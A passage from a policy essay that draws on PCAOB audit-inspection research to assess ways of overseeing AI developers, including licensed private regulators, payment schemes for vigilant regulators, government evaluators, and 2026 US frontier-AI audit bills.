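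*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) studied American audit firms using what inspectors wrote about them. An auditor that finds a serious weakness in a client's internal controls must issue an "adverse opinion" on them. These opinions became rarer between 2005 and 2009, and the SEC suspected that auditors were missing weaknesses. The PCAOB may have contributed to the decline. Its inspectors criticised internal control audits in 2006 as inefficient and too expensive, and in 2007 it adopted a new standard that cut unnecessary procedures.

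From 2010 the inspectors focused on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls. DeFond and Lennox calculated the share of each firm's inspected audits in which inspectors criticised the work on controls. They checked whether the firm issued more adverse opinions after a critical report, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year.

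Critical reports had a clear effect. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% for a firm at the 10th percentile of criticism and 5.2% for one at the 90th.

DeFond and Lennox give several reasons to doubt that auditors simply became more defensive, giving bad opinions to good clients to protect themselves. After critical inspections, firms became more likely to issue adverse opinions to clients whose accounts were materially wrong at the time. Audit fees also rose, as they should if auditors were doing more work, although the rise was statistically significant only among the larger firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. Issuing more adverse opinions was not enough to satisfy the inspectors, who assessed the testing behind an opinion, and firms that had issued more of them did not get better inspection reports.

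DeFond and Lennox also cite research finding that auditors care about inspections because a bad result harms their pay and chances of promotion. But an earlier study by Lennox and Pittman found that US audit firms did not lose a significant share of the market after unfavourable reports, and auditors say clients have little interest in the details. In Klein's account, clients should leave a firm once they learn its work is poor, but these clients could read about the poor work and mostly stayed. The improvement therefore probably came from pressure inside the firms and fear of the regulator.

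Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, in *Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, looked at investors instead of auditors. When a company announces higher profits than expected, its share price should rise more if investors believe the figures. A standard way to express this is

$$b = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

where $b$ is how strongly investors respond to each unit of surprise, $\sigma_v^2$ is the variation in companies' real performance, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variation caused by errors and manipulation. If both are 4, investors treat half of a surprise as real. If better audits cut the second to 2, they treat two-thirds of it as real, and prices move more.

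Inspections began at different times for different companies, depending on when a company's financial year ended, who its auditor was and when inspectors reached that auditor. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett could therefore compare companies already under the new system with others that were not yet under it in the same period. This helps separate the effect of inspections from that of the many other reforms Congress and the stock exchanges made after Enron, most of which would have affected both groups at the same time. They found that share prices responded significantly more to unexpected earnings once oversight began, and that trading around annual reports also increased. Investors could be wrong to trust inspected audits more, but their response, together with the studies of auditors' behaviour, is good evidence that inspection improved audits.

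One study that DeFond and Lennox mention, however, found no significant link between inspectors' criticism of work on going-concern warnings and the warnings that smaller firms later gave, perhaps because inspectors rarely criticised this work. Inspection can also fail through misconduct. Compliance Week's *All PCAOB articles* includes reports of a leak that gave KPMG's auditors an advantage before their annual inspection. Both KPMG and the PCAOB dismissed people over it.

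The US results come from a period when inspectors were becoming stricter. If George Kramer is right that inspectors have become more lenient since the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget and staff, DeFond and Lennox's findings suggest that auditors will relax and issue fewer adverse opinions, even if the law doesn't change. Researchers will be able to check this in a few years.

In Britain, compulsory reform has stalled, and the Financial Reporting Council is relying partly on its offer of fewer inspections for smaller firms. If auditors are careful because they are inspected, this offer is risky, since the smaller firms' audits have been the worst.

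### Licensing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed that a government license several private regulators and require every AI company to buy the services of one. Their later *Regulatory Markets* (2023) adds that the government could authorise these regulators to impose requirements and collect fines.

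The government would set the outcomes and leave the methods to the regulators. It might require that a lender's model refuse no more than 2% of sound applicants in any region. One private regulator might make its clients have a person review a sample of refusals, while another might connect its own testing software to their models. The lender would probably choose whichever cost it less. Clark and Hadfield say that private regulators would not compete on how well they achieve public goals, because any regulator that missed the required outcomes would lose its licence.

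This proposal answers several objections to an ordinary audit market. Companies must buy oversight, lenient sellers lose their licences, and a client whose regulator fails can move to another. Ball built on the proposal in 2025, partly because he expects AI to let small teams do much more regulatory work, and he wants competing organisations to discover how.

The government can judge a private regulator by outcomes only if it can measure them. Data breaches are far easier to count than wrongful refusals, and the risk of rare disasters is harder still to measure. If a regulator oversees five frontier developers for four years without a disaster, those 20 company-years rule out only a yearly risk above about 14% per company, with 95% confidence. A regulator whose methods allowed an average of one disaster per company every ten years could have the same record, so the government would have to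 judge the methods directly, which requires experts of its own.

A related problem is how to pay private regulators so that they stay alert. In *Both eyes open* (2023), Bova, Di Stefano and Han study this with evolutionary game theory, in which companies and regulators gradually adopt whichever strategies are most successful. They warn that the obvious approach, a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches, can backfire because companies learn how much effort their regulator makes and adjust their behaviour to it.

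Suppose companies behave safely under a vigilant regulator and unsafely under a lax one, and being vigilant costs a regulator 10. Neither regulator earns a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour, because the vigilant one's clients behave safely and the lax one misses what its clients do. The vigilant regulator therefore ends up 10 worse off. Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. In the table, each payment is 50, and the government discovers 40% of the cases that a lax regulator misses.

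| Payment scheme | Vigilant regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| 50 for each unsafe client it catches | −10 | 0 |
| 50 unless it missed unsafe behaviour | 40 | 30 |

With these invented numbers, even under the second scheme a vigilant regulator earns more than a lax one only if the government discovers more than 20% of missed cases. The scheme also stops rewarding vigilance if companies would behave safely anyway, because a lax regulator then has nothing to miss, though less harm follows. So the government can leave most of the work to private regulators, but it has to keep enough inspectors to catch some of their mistakes.

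American legislators have adopted parts of this idea. The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, would have required large frontier developers to undergo third-party audits and let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A government centre would license the auditors, and the audit requirement would apply to developers with more than \$500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

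### Government evaluators

If the government needs its own experts to supervise private evaluators, those experts could also do the evaluations. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for guidance in nine existing audit regimes, including those for aircraft safety, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. They divided each audit into three steps: developing the methods, collecting the evidence and judging it.

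Public bodies tended to do more of this work themselves where an accident could badly harm outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive, or the information was sensitive. They also did more of it in industries with few companies. Aviation officials are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, which are numerous and less dangerous, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials mainly supervise the auditors.

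Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to advanced AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive tests, particularly those that examine a model's inner workings or its ability to help build weapons. Private auditors, under public supervision, could examine companies' governance and security and run standard tests that need only ordinary access to a model. They also suggest appointing private experts from a pool and paying for the whole system from taxes and industry fees.

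The study describes what governments do but doesn't measure whether it works. Nine regimes are also too few to separate the effect of danger from that of history or politics. Its estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff is even rougher. Stein and colleagues scaled staff numbers in other industries to an AI industry worth \$25 billion. Aviation's 1,800 people became 600 to 900, but the 40 who work on nuclear cybersecurity became 1,250 to 2,000. An estimate that multiplies a team of 40 by at least 30 is too imprecise to determine how many people to hire, though it does suggest that a dozen would be too few.

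Public evaluation is more practical for frontier AI than for most industries because there are so few developers. Commenting on one proposed framework, Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with roughly five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. But the framework would let a developer release its model if the government missed its deadline, so an agency with too few staff to meet its deadlines would delay releases slightly without stopping any.

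By December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them, and the table adds Anthropic's draft.

| Proposal | Who examines the models | When the government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | If it seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Until it approves the release |
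| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | If it is dangerous, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators whom the developer may pay | If it poses an imminent risk of certain disasters, such as killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in separating evaluators from developers' money. Government staff would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, which answers Apollo Research's objection that outside tests come too late. A government evaluator also can't lose access by writing a critical report, as METR could at Anthropic. The bill would impose civil penalties and leave states free to pass stronger laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

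But the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with a single Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Private arrangements can start much sooner. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. With so little time, developers will probably turn to the few evaluators they already know, who will depend on them for access and often for fees.

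Public evaluators have conflicts of their own. A government may want its country's developers to succeed or want to use their models for defence, and it can dismiss or reassign an evaluator who gets in the way. The recent history of the PCAOB shows that a new administration can quickly weaken an independent body. Letting private evaluators work alongside the officials and publish their disagreements would be a partial safeguard.

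Government evaluators at frontier developers would also do almost nothing for the people our lender refuses. Stein and colleagues deliberately left out audits of products built on AI models, and the congressional bills are about frontier models. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York's law on hiring tools as a mandate that was apparently too narrow to change much. There are too many lenders to place officials in each one, so a common fund with public inspection would probably suit them better.

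A large public team would at first compete with METR, Apollo Research and the developers for the same few evaluators, but over time it could increase their number. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, medical products and several other fields, officials with continued access to companies learned enough to write more standardised guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. A government that trained evaluators would lose some of them to better-paid private jobs, but unlike an audit firm, it would still benefit if they did good evaluations elsewhere.
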